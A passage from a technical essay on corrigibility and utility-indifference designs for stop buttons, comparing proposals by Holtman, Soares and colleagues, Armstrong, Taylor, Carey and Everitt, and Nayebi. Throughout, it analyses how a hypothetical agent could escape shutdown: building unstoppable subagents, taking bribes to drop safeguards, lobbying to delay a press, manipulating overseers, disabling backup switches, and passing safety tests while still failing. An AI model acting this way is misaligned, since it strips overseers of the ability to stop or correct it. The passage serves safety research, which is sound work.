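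The bonus is what a purely normal agent would have earned from that state by its own standard. The amount subtracted is what a faithful shutdown agent would earn from the same state. Neither amount depends on the reward function actually in the core.

Now suppose the agent could turn R_S into a corrupted version, R_S*. After a press, its successor would act on R_S*, but the present agent scores the successor's actions with R_S. The total after a press is

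V(R_S; R_S*, x) + V(R'_N; R'_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

Without the corruption, the first and last terms cancel, leaving the normal reward. The corruption makes the first term smaller than the last, so the total falls by exactly the shutdown reward that the corrupted successor fails to earn, and the agent is not compensated for this loss.

A subagent without a stop function is different because it is part of x, so a faithful shutdown agent that started from x couldn't stop it either. The subagent therefore lowers the first and last terms by the same amount, and the loss cancels.

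This example reuses the numbers from the heavy machinery example in the previous section. The agent can choose among a rewrite of its own code that keeps the shutdown goal, a slightly more productive rewrite that deletes it, and machines with no stop function. On the shutdown goal, continuing to run after the button is pressed scores −1,000,000, and stopping properly scores 0.

| Choice | Total if no press | Shutdown score after a press | Total after a press, original f | Total after a press, f_c |
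|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that keeps the shutdown goal | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Rewrite that deletes the shutdown goal | 100 | −1,000,000 | 100 | −999,900 |
| Machines without a stop function | 100 | −1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, a faithful shutdown agent could still have stopped everything and scored 0, so f_c is 100 − 0 = 100. The total after a press is −1,000,000 + 100. With a 1% chance of a press, deleting the goal is worth 100 − 10,000 = −9,900, so the agent prefers the rewrite worth 99.9. It would delete the goal only if it thought the chance of a press was below one in ten million. In the bottom row, a faithful shutdown agent would also score −1,000,000, so f_c is 1,000,100, which cancels the damage in the total.

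Holtman's proof contains the same expression for a corrupted successor. It compares two actions that differ only in whether they change R_S, and shows that the action that changes R_S scores lower. The proof requires some chance that the stop button is pressed, and assumes that the successor reliably follows its altered goals. It doesn't cover a rewrite that also brings a gain, but the penalty in the table follows from the same formula.

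Each side is therefore right about its own formula. The original f subtracts the shutdown utility that the agent expects given the action it actually takes, so an action that corrupts the shutdown goal also lowers the amount subtracted. Moving the reward function into the world wouldn't change this by itself, and Holtman's result also depends on subtracting a term based on an agent that stays faithful to R_S.

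The protection also depends on how the model separates r from x. Suppose the agent writes a new program on another computer, hands over its work, and leaves its own core intact but idle. Most people would call the new program a successor, but in Holtman's model it belongs to x, so f_c compensates the agent for any harm the program does after a press. Holtman doesn't discuss this case, but it suggests that an agent could preserve its own reward function and still escape the button, with only its ordinary interest in controlling its subagents to deter it.

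The agent's reason to protect R can also help designers protect the button. In one of Holtman's designs, a remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that permits it to keep using its normal goal. A process in the core checks the signature and, if the messages stop, responds as if the button had been pressed. This process is part of what R protects, so the agent has a reason to leave it alone. The agent could still steal the signing key and send itself false messages, so the centre needs security that would take a great deal of resources to break.

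### Reward changes and bribes in the car factory

Holtman also ran simulations in his car factory model, where a petrol car is worth 2 points before the stop button is pressed and −2 after, and an electric car is always worth 1. At the third time step, the agent could change one number in its reward function while building its usual ten petrol cars.

In one set of runs, the change altered the value of electric cars in the normal goal. The agent was indifferent to values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, because petrol cars would still be worth more and its successor would behave the same way. It refused values of 2, 2.5 and 3. At exactly 2, the successor might build either kind of car, which lowers the expected score under the present function. In another set, the change altered the value of petrol cars in the shutdown goal. The agent tolerated a change from −2 to 0.5, which left electric cars the better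 choice, and refused changes to 1, 1.5 and 2.

These results match the theory, but they come from an agent that knows exactly how its world works. An agent with a less accurate model might wrongly judge a change harmless and accept it.

Holtman then added a character called the Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free petrol cars if the agent sets f_c to zero. The agent refused bribes of up to 4 cars but accepted a bribe of 6. Its successor, which no longer had a compensation term, lobbied to delay the pressing of the stop button.

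The loss is small because the agent has little reason to protect the compensation term itself. The successor still obeys the shutdown goal after a press, and the present agent is indifferent to when the press comes. By the present agent's standard, the main loss is the production that the successor gives up to lobby, which was one car in each of five rounds. The argument about corrupted successors protects the shutdown goal strongly, but it protects the part of the design that prevents manipulation much more weakly.

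At some levels of lobbying power, the agent started lobbying before the Cat arrived. It foresaw that it would take the bribe, so it brought the press forward to make its successor's actions score better by its current function. An agent that expects to lose its indifference can therefore have a reason to manipulate people while it is still indifferent.

Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent then refused 5,004 cars in exchange for such a change but accepted 5,006, because each petrol car is worth 2 points and 5,000 extra cars cancel the penalty. However, a large penalty may lead the agent to divert resources to guarding its core against very unlikely events, such as a meteorite strike. It also makes the agent easier to blackmail. If someone threatens to alter its reward function unless it hands over 2 cars, worth 4 points, the agent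 should comply whenever it thinks the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out.

No penalty helps against Holtman's other character, the Unstoppable Weasel, which gets into the core and chews the wiring whatever the agent does.

### What the proof assumes

Holtman proves more generally that his agent acts like a purely normal agent before a press and like a pure shutdown agent after it. The proof relies on three constraints, C1 to C3.

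C1 requires that the agent can always preserve its reward function exactly, and that doing so is always among its best options. Holtman adds a tie-breaking rule that makes the agent choose such an option, which rules out even harmless edits. The Weasel violates C1 by leaving the agent no way to preserve the function, and the Cat violates it by offering the agent a better option that changes the function. Once the function has changed, the proof no longer establishes how the successor will behave. The theorem therefore assumes that the design survives, and Holtman supports this assumption with the separate argument about corrupted successors. He thinks that some version of C1 is unavoidable, and that whether it holds in practice will depend on how robust the agent is and on the society around it.

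C2 requires each reward function to give the same events the same score, whichever function is in the agent's core. Without C2, the combined agent and a pure shutdown agent could score identical events differently, and so act differently after a button press. Designers can meet it easily, and every reward function in the paper does.

C3 requires the rest of the world to behave the same way whichever of the three functions, R, R'_N or R_S, is in the core. Holtman noticed the need for C3 when he couldn't complete the proof, and then found that without it the agent can build a device that inspects the core and sabotages electric-car production if the core contains only R_S. The real core contains R, so the device never goes off. But f_c subtracts what an imagined agent with only R_S would earn, and for that agent the device does go off.

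Suppose that shutting down properly is worth 10 points and the normal goal 100. Without the device, a press is worth 10 + (100 − 10) = 100, the same as no press. If the device reduces the imagined agent's 10 points to 0, a press is worth 10 + (100 − 0) = 110. The agent therefore gains 10 points from a press, and in Holtman's simulations it built the device and lobbied for the press to come sooner. He calls this "virtual self-sabotage".

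One defence is to shield the core and surround it with noise generators, so that no device can tell which function is inside. This may fail if the agent misunderstands physics, because it could build a detector that works only under its own mistaken model. Holtman prefers to change the compensation term. In his improved version, both imagined agents keep R in their cores but act as if only one of R's two goals counted. A detector would then find the same function in the real and imagined cases, and the proof needs only a form of C1.

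This improvement seems to weaken the protection against corrupted rewrites. Holtman calculates the new term starting from the reward function that is actually in the core. If a rewrite has made the agent ignore the button, the imagined shutdown agent ignores it too, and the amount subtracted falls as much as the real shutdown score does. The agent would then be compensated for the damage, as it is under the original f. Holtman proves that the agent protects R_S only for f_c. Calculating both parts of the new term as if R were still in place would apparently fix the problem.

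### Protecting a counterfactual planner's core

In Holtman's 2021 counterfactual planning design, the stop rule runs in the agent's computing core, so it works only while the core stays intact. The agent has no direct reason to attack the rule, but it may damage the core for an unrelated reason.

Holtman's example is an agent rewarded according to the number of paperclips recorded in its input registers, small memory slots in the core. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the number to these registers. In its planning world, the agent can raise the number by making more paperclips, by tampering with the sensor, or by altering the core so that it writes larger numbers directly. Altering the core could also break the stop rule.

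In the plan, the imagined agent can keep acting after its core has been destroyed, because the planning world takes its actions directly from the plan, not from a working core. The planner is outside the world in which it plans, much like an agent with a Platonic reward function. If tampering had even a 1% chance of putting a number like 10^10,000 in the registers, it would be the best plan.

The interlock that stops the agent when its expected utility exceeds a ceiling would catch such a plan. Holtman also wants to keep the agent from choosing it, and begins by limiting the reward. If the agent can earn at most 5,000 points per time step, the total reward from tampering can't exceed a fixed amount, B, which is 50,000 if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

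He then puts burglar-alarm sensors around the core and the paperclip counter to create two safety zones. Any object that enters a zone triggers a penalty of β × B, where the designers choose β. Suppose β is 200 and the agent has a tampering plan with a 99% chance of going undetected. The expected penalty is 1% × 200B = 2B and the gain is at most B, so the agent expects to lose at least B and rejects the plan.

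The penalty factor has to be larger than one divided by the chance of detection. A factor of 200 is enough if that chance is 1%, which requires more than 100, but not if it is 0.1%, which requires more than 1,000. The agent acts on its own estimate of the chance, so it may still break in if it wrongly believes it has found a way past the sensors. Very high factors are also a problem, because the agent may defend the zones in ways that endanger bystanders.

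Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here, since the agent still has a reason to search for ways around the sensors. Holtman's answer is a decoy button in a third safety zone. Pressing it earns the agent more than B, but entering the zone carries a penalty larger than the button's reward and smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors will therefore press the button first, which triggers an interlock that shuts the agent down. As with the stop button, the agent has no direct reason to disable this interlock beforehand.

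If people can read and edit the planning world, they can also add an imaginary barrier around the core instead of building a real one. None of these measures removes the risk entirely. A learned model can incorrectly predict what will damage the core, and an agent that tries random actions to learn may hit the core by chance. Holtman recommends several layers of protection, so that no single failure makes the agent unsafe.

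### Can anyone check a rewritten agent?

If an agent might have lost its safety properties, its overseers could try to verify the new version before letting it run. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with ranked safety goals that its subagents inherit, but also considers an attacker who overwrites those goals. The paper examines whether a program could inspect any such altered agent, together with its environment, and decide whether the agent has any chance of ever breaking the rules of corrigible behaviour.

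Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every agent, whether that agent is safe. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever finish, which no program can solve in every case. For any program P, we can build an agent that idles while it runs P, then does something catastrophic if P finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether P finishes, and so would solve the halting problem.

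The result concerns arbitrary agents and unlimited time. It doesn't prevent designers from proving that one particular agent is safe, or from allowing only rewrites that come with a proof. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions, and instead has the verifier check only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a randomised test can then settle the question in reasonable computing time by simulating the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it breaks the rules.

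The test is weaker than the definition of safety it is meant to check. The definition requires the chance of a violation within the time limit to be zero, but an agent passes the test in Nayebi's proof if its estimated failure rate is below one in four. An agent that broke the rules in 10% of runs would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help, but an agent that fails once in a million runs would still pass a test of a thousand runs about 99.9% of the time. An agent rewritten to ignore its button only after the last step of the test would pass every time.

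## Can the design be changed so that subagents stop too?

The original compensation term leads an agent to leave stop functions out of the machines it builds, because the term compensates the agent for any damage those machines do after the button is pressed. A repair has to make that damage matter to the agent again, but an agent that stands to gain or lose from a shutdown usually has a reason to prevent or hasten it. Several repairs avoid this problem at least partly. They still need a shutdown goal that covers the right machines, and most of them make the agent act on a false assumption about its button.

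### The second assembly line

Holtman tested two repairs in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using his car factory. Each petrol car made after the stop button is pressed loses the agent 2 points, and each electric car earns it 1. At the third time step, the agent can pause production to build a second assembly line, where a subagent makes ten petrol cars per step. It can choose between two subagents that take the same resources to build. One stops production when the main agent signals it, while the other can't process signals and keeps making petrol cars whatever happens.

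Holtman gave this choice to four agents:

| Agent | Second line it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Heavy, to delay the press |
| Full compensation | Either | None |
| Full compensation plus a penalty for poor shutdown prospects | Stoppable | None |
| 90% compensation | Stoppable | Two rounds, to delay the press |

The agent without compensation chooses the stoppable line because it counts the points it would lose after the press. It sends the stop signal one step early, since the signal takes a step to arrive. The agents with full compensation wait until someone has pressed the button before they send it. The second line then makes ten more petrol cars, which loses 20 points under the shutdown goal, but the agents ignore this loss when they plan. So the penalty makes the agent build the stoppable line, but the agent still prepares for the press less well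 than an ordinary agent would.

### A penalty for poor shutdown prospects

The penalty, g_c, is added to the normal goal. At every step before anyone presses the stop button, the agent calculates how many points an agent with only the shutdown goal could earn if it took over immediately. If that number is below a threshold, which Holtman set at 5, the agent loses 10,000 points.

Holtman introduced g_c to make the agent maintain its electric-car machinery, and with the penalty it gave up one car to prevent the breakdown. The same check rules out the unstoppable line. Suppose the factory runs indefinitely and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before:

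| Second line | Points per step after a press | Shutdown prospects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No |
| Ten cars per step, stoppable | −10 at first, then 10 | 80 | No |
| Ten cars per step, unstoppable | −10 | −100 | Yes |
| Four cars per step, unstoppable | 2 | 20 | No |

The penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby. The compensation term is based on an imagined future in which the button isn't pressed, and the penalty applies there too, so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed.

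This repair settles the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by changing what counts as normal behaviour. The agent will give up as much as 10,000 points to keep its shutdown prospects above the threshold, but none to improve them further. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that an unstoppable line making four petrol cars per step escapes the penalty, because the electric cars outweigh the real damage it does after a press. A threshold of 50 would penalise this line, but a threshold of 90 would also penalise the stoppable one. The designers therefore need a good idea of what a successful shutdown is worth before they start the agent.

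Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies here. If an unstoppable machine is more productive, the agent still gains by finding one that the check fails to detect, or one that yields enough to offset the 10,000 points.

### Partial compensation

The other repair multiplies the compensation term by 0.9, so that the agent bears a tenth of whatever a press costs it. In general, if the agent receives a share c of full compensation, a press costs it

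(1 − c) × (normal utility without a press − shutdown utility after one)

In the heavy-machinery example, the normal and shutdown utilities are 100 and −1,000,000 without a stop function, and 99.9 and 0 with one. With 90% compensation, a press lowers the agent's total by about 100,000 units if the machines can't stop and by about 10 if they can. At a 1% chance of a press, the expected total is about −900 without the stop function and 99.8 with it, so the agent includes it.

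Those 10 units also give the agent a reason to prevent the stop button from being pressed. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with 90% compensation lobbied twice and delayed the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8.

A share closer to 1 seems to help in some cases but not others. With 99.99% compensation, the agent loses about 100 units from a press if the machines can't stop and only 0.01 if they can. At a 1% chance of a press, it would still include the stop function and would have almost no reason to lobby. But it would leave the function out if it thought the chance of a press was below about 0.1%. And if unstoppable machines came into existence by accident, the agent would lose as much as its entire normal utility from a press, so its motive to resist would be strongest when the overseers most needed the button.

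### The engine factory

Both repairs depend on the loss a subagent causes under the shutdown goal, so they don't work on a subagent whose output that goal doesn't measure. Holtman's engine maker is an example, since the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. Building an engine line without a stop function doesn't change the shutdown prospects, so g_c doesn't apply. Partial compensation has no effect either, because it makes the agent bear a tenth of the loss under the shutdown goal, and here that loss is zero.

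One of Holtman's suggestions is for society to make sure that parts with stop functions are always cheaper than parts without them. If agents usually build subagents from parts they buy, an agent that cares only about its normal goal will then buy the parts with stop functions. In the machinery example, a saving of more than 0.1 units would be enough, so the agent's sensitivity to tiny differences becomes an advantage. Lower prices do little about an agent that writes its own software, as the one in the machinery example does.

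A more direct remedy would be to penalise the agent for any subagent it created that nobody can stop. The designers would then have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman's mathematical model doesn't help with these definitions, because it represents machines, subagents, people and the weather in the same way, as processes in the world.

To show the difficulty, Holtman imagines a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, whose members build petrol engines for the agent's cars for fun. After the stop button is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club. If it does, and the members want to start another with their own money, a strict rule might require the agent to stop them. A definition that covers everything the agent set in motion would therefore give it power over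 people, while a narrower one would leave some of its projects running.

Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point. "Stop" could then mean minimizing motion and some kinds of energy conversion in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This would cover an engine line that belongs to the agent, but not obviously one that it had sold or given away before the button was pressed. Carey and Everitt also point out that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. They think an ideal shutdown would return control to the user responsibly.

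If the shutdown goal makes the agent accept new instructions, the designers could wait until after the button is pressed to name the engine line and tell the agent to close it. But the agent might be unable to close it, because the design gave it no reason to keep that ability before the press.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference does without a compensation term. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, analysed the idea and raised two objections, and Carey and Everitt later proved a guarantee for it. In their version, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

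E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

R_N is the normal goal, R_S is the shutdown goal, and the request is the overseers' instruction to shut down. The "do" operator sets the request from outside and leaves everything before it unchanged. This differs from ordinary conditioning, where an agent that conditions on there being no request can infer that its overseers were probably satisfied. When the calculation instead sets the request to "no", the overseers may still be dissatisfied.

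The agent therefore plans for two imagined cases at once. It has to take its first action before it knows which case it is in, so that action must serve both. Nothing it does can change how much each case counts, so it gains nothing by talking people into or out of a request.

Both terms also have a plus sign. Harm after a request lowers the total, and nothing pays it back. In the machinery example, the preference reverses:

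| Design | No stop function | Stop function | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 100 | 99.9 | No stop function |
| Full compensation plus a one-off penalty of 10,000 | −9,900 | 99.9 | Stop function |
| 90% compensation, 1% chance of a press | −900.1 | 99.8 | Stop function |
| Causal indifference | −999,900 | 99.9 | Stop function |

The last row adds the two cases, 100 − 1,000,000 for the first kind of software and 99.9 + 0 for the second. The calculation doesn't use the chance of a request.

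Taylor's version lets the designers give the two cases different weights. With these numbers, the agent includes the stop function as long as the shutdown case has a weight above about one in ten million. An agent without any compensation has the same threshold, but its weight is the probability it assigns to a press, which it can try to change. Causal indifference replaces that probability with a number that the designers choose and the agent can't influence, so it can give the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown without giving it a reason to make one more or less likely. If the designers put almost all the weight on the case without a press, the result is a form of utility indifference.

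The fixed weight also causes problems. If the real chance of a request were one in a billion, an agent that weights the two cases equally would give up the whole project for the stop function, while an ordinary agent would not give up 0.1 units for it. Taylor also expects the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees whether anyone presses the button, because it can choose better once it knows which goal applies.

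### What the guarantee covers

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 17 guarantees, under two conditions, that an agent will choose a policy under which it and all its subagents stop when told to. The agent's shutdown goal subtracts k points if it or any subagent is still running after a request, and the guarantee holds for some sufficiently large k. The first condition is that, once k is large enough, the highest-scoring policies keep the overseers vigilant enough to request shutdown whenever they have reason to, and leave people no worse off than a neutral level if the agent stops. The second is that at least one available policy obeys every request.

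The proof compares the best possible score of a disobedient policy with the worst possible score of an obedient one. Let η be the largest absolute value of the expected normal reward under any policy. A policy that leaves something running after a fraction p of requests scores at most η − kp. An obedient policy never incurs the penalty, so it scores at least −η. The obedient policy therefore scores higher whenever kp is larger than 2η. If η is 100, any k above 200 is enough when the machines never stop, but k has to be above 200,000 when they ignore only one request in a thousand.

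The guarantee for causal indifference holds as long as one obedient policy exists, because the agent has a reason to choose such a policy. The guarantee for utility indifference needs a stronger condition, and building machines without a stop function violates it.

The result settles the machinery example but not the engine factory example. Carey and Everitt's model defines shutdown to include all subagents, so the engine line is included in shutdown by assumption. Someone building such an agent would have to put that definition into practice, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown. The condition about vigilance is also a large assumption, and they construct an example in which a causally indifferent agent violates it.

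### Taylor's two objections

Taylor makes the two imagined cases concrete with a three-sided die that the agent can't see. Two of the results have the same tiny probability. One sets off a hidden mechanism that keeps the button from going down, and the other sets off a mechanism that pushes it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two unlikely results, using the normal goal if the button is jammed and the shutdown goal if it is pushed automatically. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those two cases, so the agent has no reason to do either. But the agent also ignores the case where the button works normally, which is almost certain to be the real one.

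Taylor's first objection is that the agent will make bad bets. In the cases it cares about, the button's state doesn't depend on what people want. Suppose people try to press the button 10% of the time, and another agent offers a bet that wins 2 units if the button's state doesn't match people's intentions and loses 1 unit if it does. The two fail to match 10% of the time when the button jams and 90% of the time when it goes down by itself. If the agent weights these cases equally and values the winnings under both goals, it expects to gain half a unit. In practice the button nearly always does what people want, so the agent loses 1 unit almost every time.

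Designers might accept some losses of this kind in return for subagents that stop, and they could forbid explicit bets. But ordinary decisions can contain the same mistake. People may press the button mainly when a machine has gone out of control, but the agent calculates as if a press were just as likely when everything works. It will therefore undervalue a stop function that works on runaway machines compared with one that works only on healthy ones. A large shutdown penalty may still lead it to choose the better function, but by a smaller margin than the designers intended.

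The second objection is more worrying. If people press the button and it fails, they will try to stop the agent in other ways, such as with bombs, in Taylor's example. This would reduce the agent's normal utility, which is what it pursues when the button is jammed. Suppose again that people try to press the button 10% of the time, and that their other methods would destroy half of a project worth 100 units. The agent then expects to lose 5 units if the button is jammed. If it weights the two cases equally, it will give up almost 5 units of normal utility to keep people from using those methods, for example by manipulating them psychologically.

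The problem isn't rare even if a real button hardly ever jams, because the agent can't see the die and has to take its precautions beforehand, when the button almost certainly works. People might instead stop the machines with a separate emergency switch, so the agent has a reason to leave that switch out or disable it. The formula used by Soares and colleagues, which conditions on the button not being pressed, seems to create less of this motive, because people who haven't pressed a working button probably didn't want to. Causal indifference therefore gives the agent a reason to make subagents obey the official request, but also a new reason to weaken backup ways of stopping them.

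Taylor considers asking people not to use other ways to stop the system if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. Choosing carefully which event the calculation sets from outside may help. Carey and Everitt's version sets the overseers' request rather than the state of the button, as Taylor's does, so it doesn't have to imagine people pressing a button that doesn't work. The motive probably remains, though, because dissatisfied people who make no request in the imagined case could still cut the power.

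Taylor traces both objections to the agent's disregard for the most likely cases. Taylor would prefer a design that doesn't need a causal counterfactual, but is unsure whether one exists.

### Armstrong's 2015 version

Soares and colleagues don't explain how Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids the failure in Theorem 6. That version, described in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), calculates compensation when the agent's goal changes, as the value of the old goal minus the value of the new one.

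*Proper value learning through indifference*, an online essay on the same idea, explains this kind of compensation as a price. In its example, the payment that should persuade Gandhi to become a mass murderer is the difference, by his present values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer. At that price he neither loses nor gains. Such compensation can also make an agent careless. If Gandhi expects the full price, he has no reason to lock away the weapons first, because every additional death raises the payment.

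Armstrong's formula seems to give the same result for the heavy machinery. The agent's total after the change is −1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 100 = 100 if the machines can't stop, and 0 − 0 + 99.9 = 99.9 if they can. The agent therefore prefers the unstoppable machines by 0.1 units, as in Theorem 6. This fits Armstrong's warning that the agent will sacrifice its future goal for tiny gains under its present one.

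One way to reconcile this with the statement by Soares and colleagues is to separate the agent's own shutdown behaviour from that of its subagents, since they apply Theorem 6 to both. If the amount subtracted is what a faithful follower of the new goal would achieve, the agent receives no compensation for corrupting that goal in itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate its compensation when the button is pressed. Holtman's f_c does this, and it protects the shutdown goal inside the agent but not the stop functions of its machines. On this reading, Armstrong's version helps with self-modification but not with subagents.

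Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's agent would take bad gambles, which could happen as follows. Suppose the agent knows there is a 90% chance that its stop button will be pressed. Someone offers it a bet that wins 1 unit if no press comes and loses 50 if one does. The agent accepts because it loses only after a press, and compensation then puts it where it would have been without one. It could report the 90% chance correctly, but it chooses as if it were certain that no press would come. Soares and colleagues count this kind of behaviour as a defect, while Armstrong and O'Rourke treat it as a tool.

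Another essay, *Learning values versus indifference*, describes the trade-off more generally. A fully compensated agent has no reason to manipulate the process by which it learns its values, but also no reason to preserve it. The essay considers a smaller compensatory reward that would remove the incentive to manipulate while keeping the desire to learn, but it reports many problems with this idea and gives no working version.

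### An agent made of two parts

A 2024 proposal keeps the "do" operator but replaces the sum with a veto. It builds one agent from two expected-utility maximisers. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if something outside the agent had set the button to "not pressed". The other pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if the button were set to "pressed". The agent acts only if both agree; otherwise it takes a default action.

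The normal part is certain the button will never be pressed, so it agrees to give up all its influence if a press happens. The shutdown part is certain of the opposite and agrees to give up all its influence if the button isn't pressed. Once the real state of the button is known, the part that was right directs the agent from then on. Before that point, any action has to be at least as good as the default for both parts.

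This rules out the heavy machinery without a stop function. If the default is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to both parts, the shutdown part compares 0 with −1,000,000 and vetoes the plan. A veto is also stricter than adding the two utilities together. If unstoppable machines yielded 2,000,000 units of normal utility, a causally indifferent agent would build them because the total would still be positive, but the shutdown part would block them however much normal utility they yielded.

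However, the veto can also block useful work. Machines with a stop function are worth 0 to the shutdown part, the same as doing nothing, so it has no reason to agree to them. If there is even a one in a million chance that they will fail to stop, their expected value to that part is −1, and it vetoes the whole project. The designers have to arrange the default action and the shutdown goal so that some useful work leaves the shutdown part better off than doing nothing would. They also have to decide how the parts bargain over the remaining choices and ensure that neither part escapes the arrangement and acts alone.

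The button itself causes other difficulties. The two parts need a shared understanding of "pressed" that matches what people mean by the word and stays the same as the agent learns more about the world. Neither part has a reason to keep the button working or its operators alive, since both treat whether it is pressed as already settled. If people can press the button at any time, the natural extension has one part for each possible moment and another for the case where no one presses it, and each part has a veto.

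The proposal also has many of the same problems as causal indifference. Both parts assume that the button's state is independent of what people do, so an outsider could offer them the kind of bet that Taylor describes. The normal part plans for a world in which the button stays up even if people try to press it, so it would have an incentive to stop them from shutting the system down by other methods. The shutdown part would object only if this interfered with its own goal.

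### A cap on the agent's projected power

Finally, Holtman's counterfactual planner caps expected utility, which limits how much a subagent can add to the agent's power. How well the cap works depends on when the agent foresees that gain.

Suppose the ceiling is 200 units and the agent now expects 100. If the agent plans to build a more capable second agent that would raise the forecast to 1,000, the interlock can stop it before construction begins. But the agent may start a subagent that it expects will raise the forecast only to 150. If that subagent then discovers a much better way of working and the forecast jumps to 1,000, the interlock stops the main agent and leaves the subagent running. A lower ceiling would leave less room for such surprises, but it would also stop the agent during more of its useful work.

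The cap also doesn't distinguish stoppable subagents from unstoppable ones. In the machinery example, the two kinds of software yield 99.9 and 100 units, so no practical cap would allow one and forbid the other. The cap gives the agent no reason to choose the stoppable kind, because the agent never plans for being stopped. An agent could run many small machines without stop functions and stay below the cap.

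## Can the indifference formula itself reward influencing the overseers?

An indifference design compares the agent's plans in a case where no correction takes effect. People's actions can still change how much that case is worth, so the agent may gain by influencing them. Under the formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent gains if people press the stop button after bad news but not after good news. Under Holtman's formula, it can gain by delaying a correction that it is otherwise indifferent to.

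### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a coin toss. The agent's normal goal is worth 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the stop button if the coin lands tails. It then makes a single observation of both the coin and the button.

By Theorem 4, the agent ranks these two actions by the normal utility it expects given that the button is not pressed. If it only watches, whether the button is pressed is independent of the coin, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds it.

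The arm does not affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down, having gained nothing. But the compensation term f then gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, which is 10 with the arm in place.

The same reasoning favours long-shot gambles. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 units, and a gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000 units and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 1 unit on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button after every loss, the gamble is worth 1,000 units under the formula. The agent therefore gives up its work for a gamble that ends in shutdown 999 times out of 1,000.

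The agent also has a reason to remove anything that causes a press after good news. If someone else has installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the button stays up only on tails, and watching is worth 0. Removing the arm raises that value to 5. The formula can therefore lead the agent to break both the ban on causing a press and the ban on preventing one.

### Overseers in place of the arm

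People who react to news can play the same part as the arm. Suppose an agent tests a faster production process, which has a 50% chance of working. Success is worth 10 units of normal utility and failure is worth nothing. The value of the test then depends on when the overseers tend to press the button:

| Chance of a press after success | Chance of a press after failure | Overall chance of a press | Value of the test to the agent |
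|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 9 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 10 |

The overall chance of a press is the same in every row. Theorem 4 implies that the agent won't give up normal utility just to change that chance, but it will do so to change which results lead to a press. If its overseers press mostly after success, it would give up almost 8 units to make them press mostly after failure instead.

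Overseers who press the stop button after the agent succeeds at its normal goal may be doing their job well. That goal can contain mistakes, so a result that scores very highly on it may alarm them. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent expecting this reaction would have an incentive to modify its programmers so that they no longer reacted that way. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the agent could gain by making its overseers less vigilant.

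An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever its results are poor, so that people press the button for it. In the example, it might arrange to wreck the machinery if the process fails. If people then always press the button, the damage doesn't lower the agent's score, because the formula counts normal utility only when the button isn't pressed, and the compensation term cancels any harm under the shutdown goal.

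### The link to evidential decision theory

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the outcome would probably be, given the news that the agent had taken it. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the evidential approach in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, someone following it might cancel a medical test because people who skip such tests tend to be healthier, even though cancelling would not improve their health.

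Once the arm exists, an unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads, and the formula rewards the agent as if the arm had caused the heads. This happens even if the agent knows that the coin is fair and predicts exactly what the arm will do. Because the evidential reasoning is in the compensation term rather than in the agent's decision theory, an agent that followed causal decision theory would still build the arm if it had the same formula.

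One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods makes an agent act as if an event could never happen, by giving it a constant reward whenever the event does happen. They prove that this works for "unriggable" events, whose probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If a button press were unriggable, the agent might still make bad bets that it won't happen, but it couldn't change the probability of a press by building the arm or changing its overseers' habits. In practice, people decide whether to press partly by watching the agent, so it will usually have some influence over their decision.

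Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and it does in the coin example. If the calculation sets the button to "not pressed" from outside, the coin is still equally likely to land either way, with or without the arm. Both actions are worth 5, so any effort needed to build the arm makes building it the worse choice. The test of the production process is also worth 5 in every row of the table. Causal indifference uses this kind of calculation, so it removes the incentive to manage the news. However, Carey and Everitt note that such an agent has no incentive to inform its overseers properly.

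Armstrong and O'Rourke achieve something similar with their concert robot, which would otherwise give out too many wristbands to sell more drinks. A person checks the ID of 1% of guests at random. In one version, the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on these checks. It gains reward if a checked guest has a valid ID and loses reward if not. Handing out wristbands can't affect who has a valid ID or whom the person checks, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

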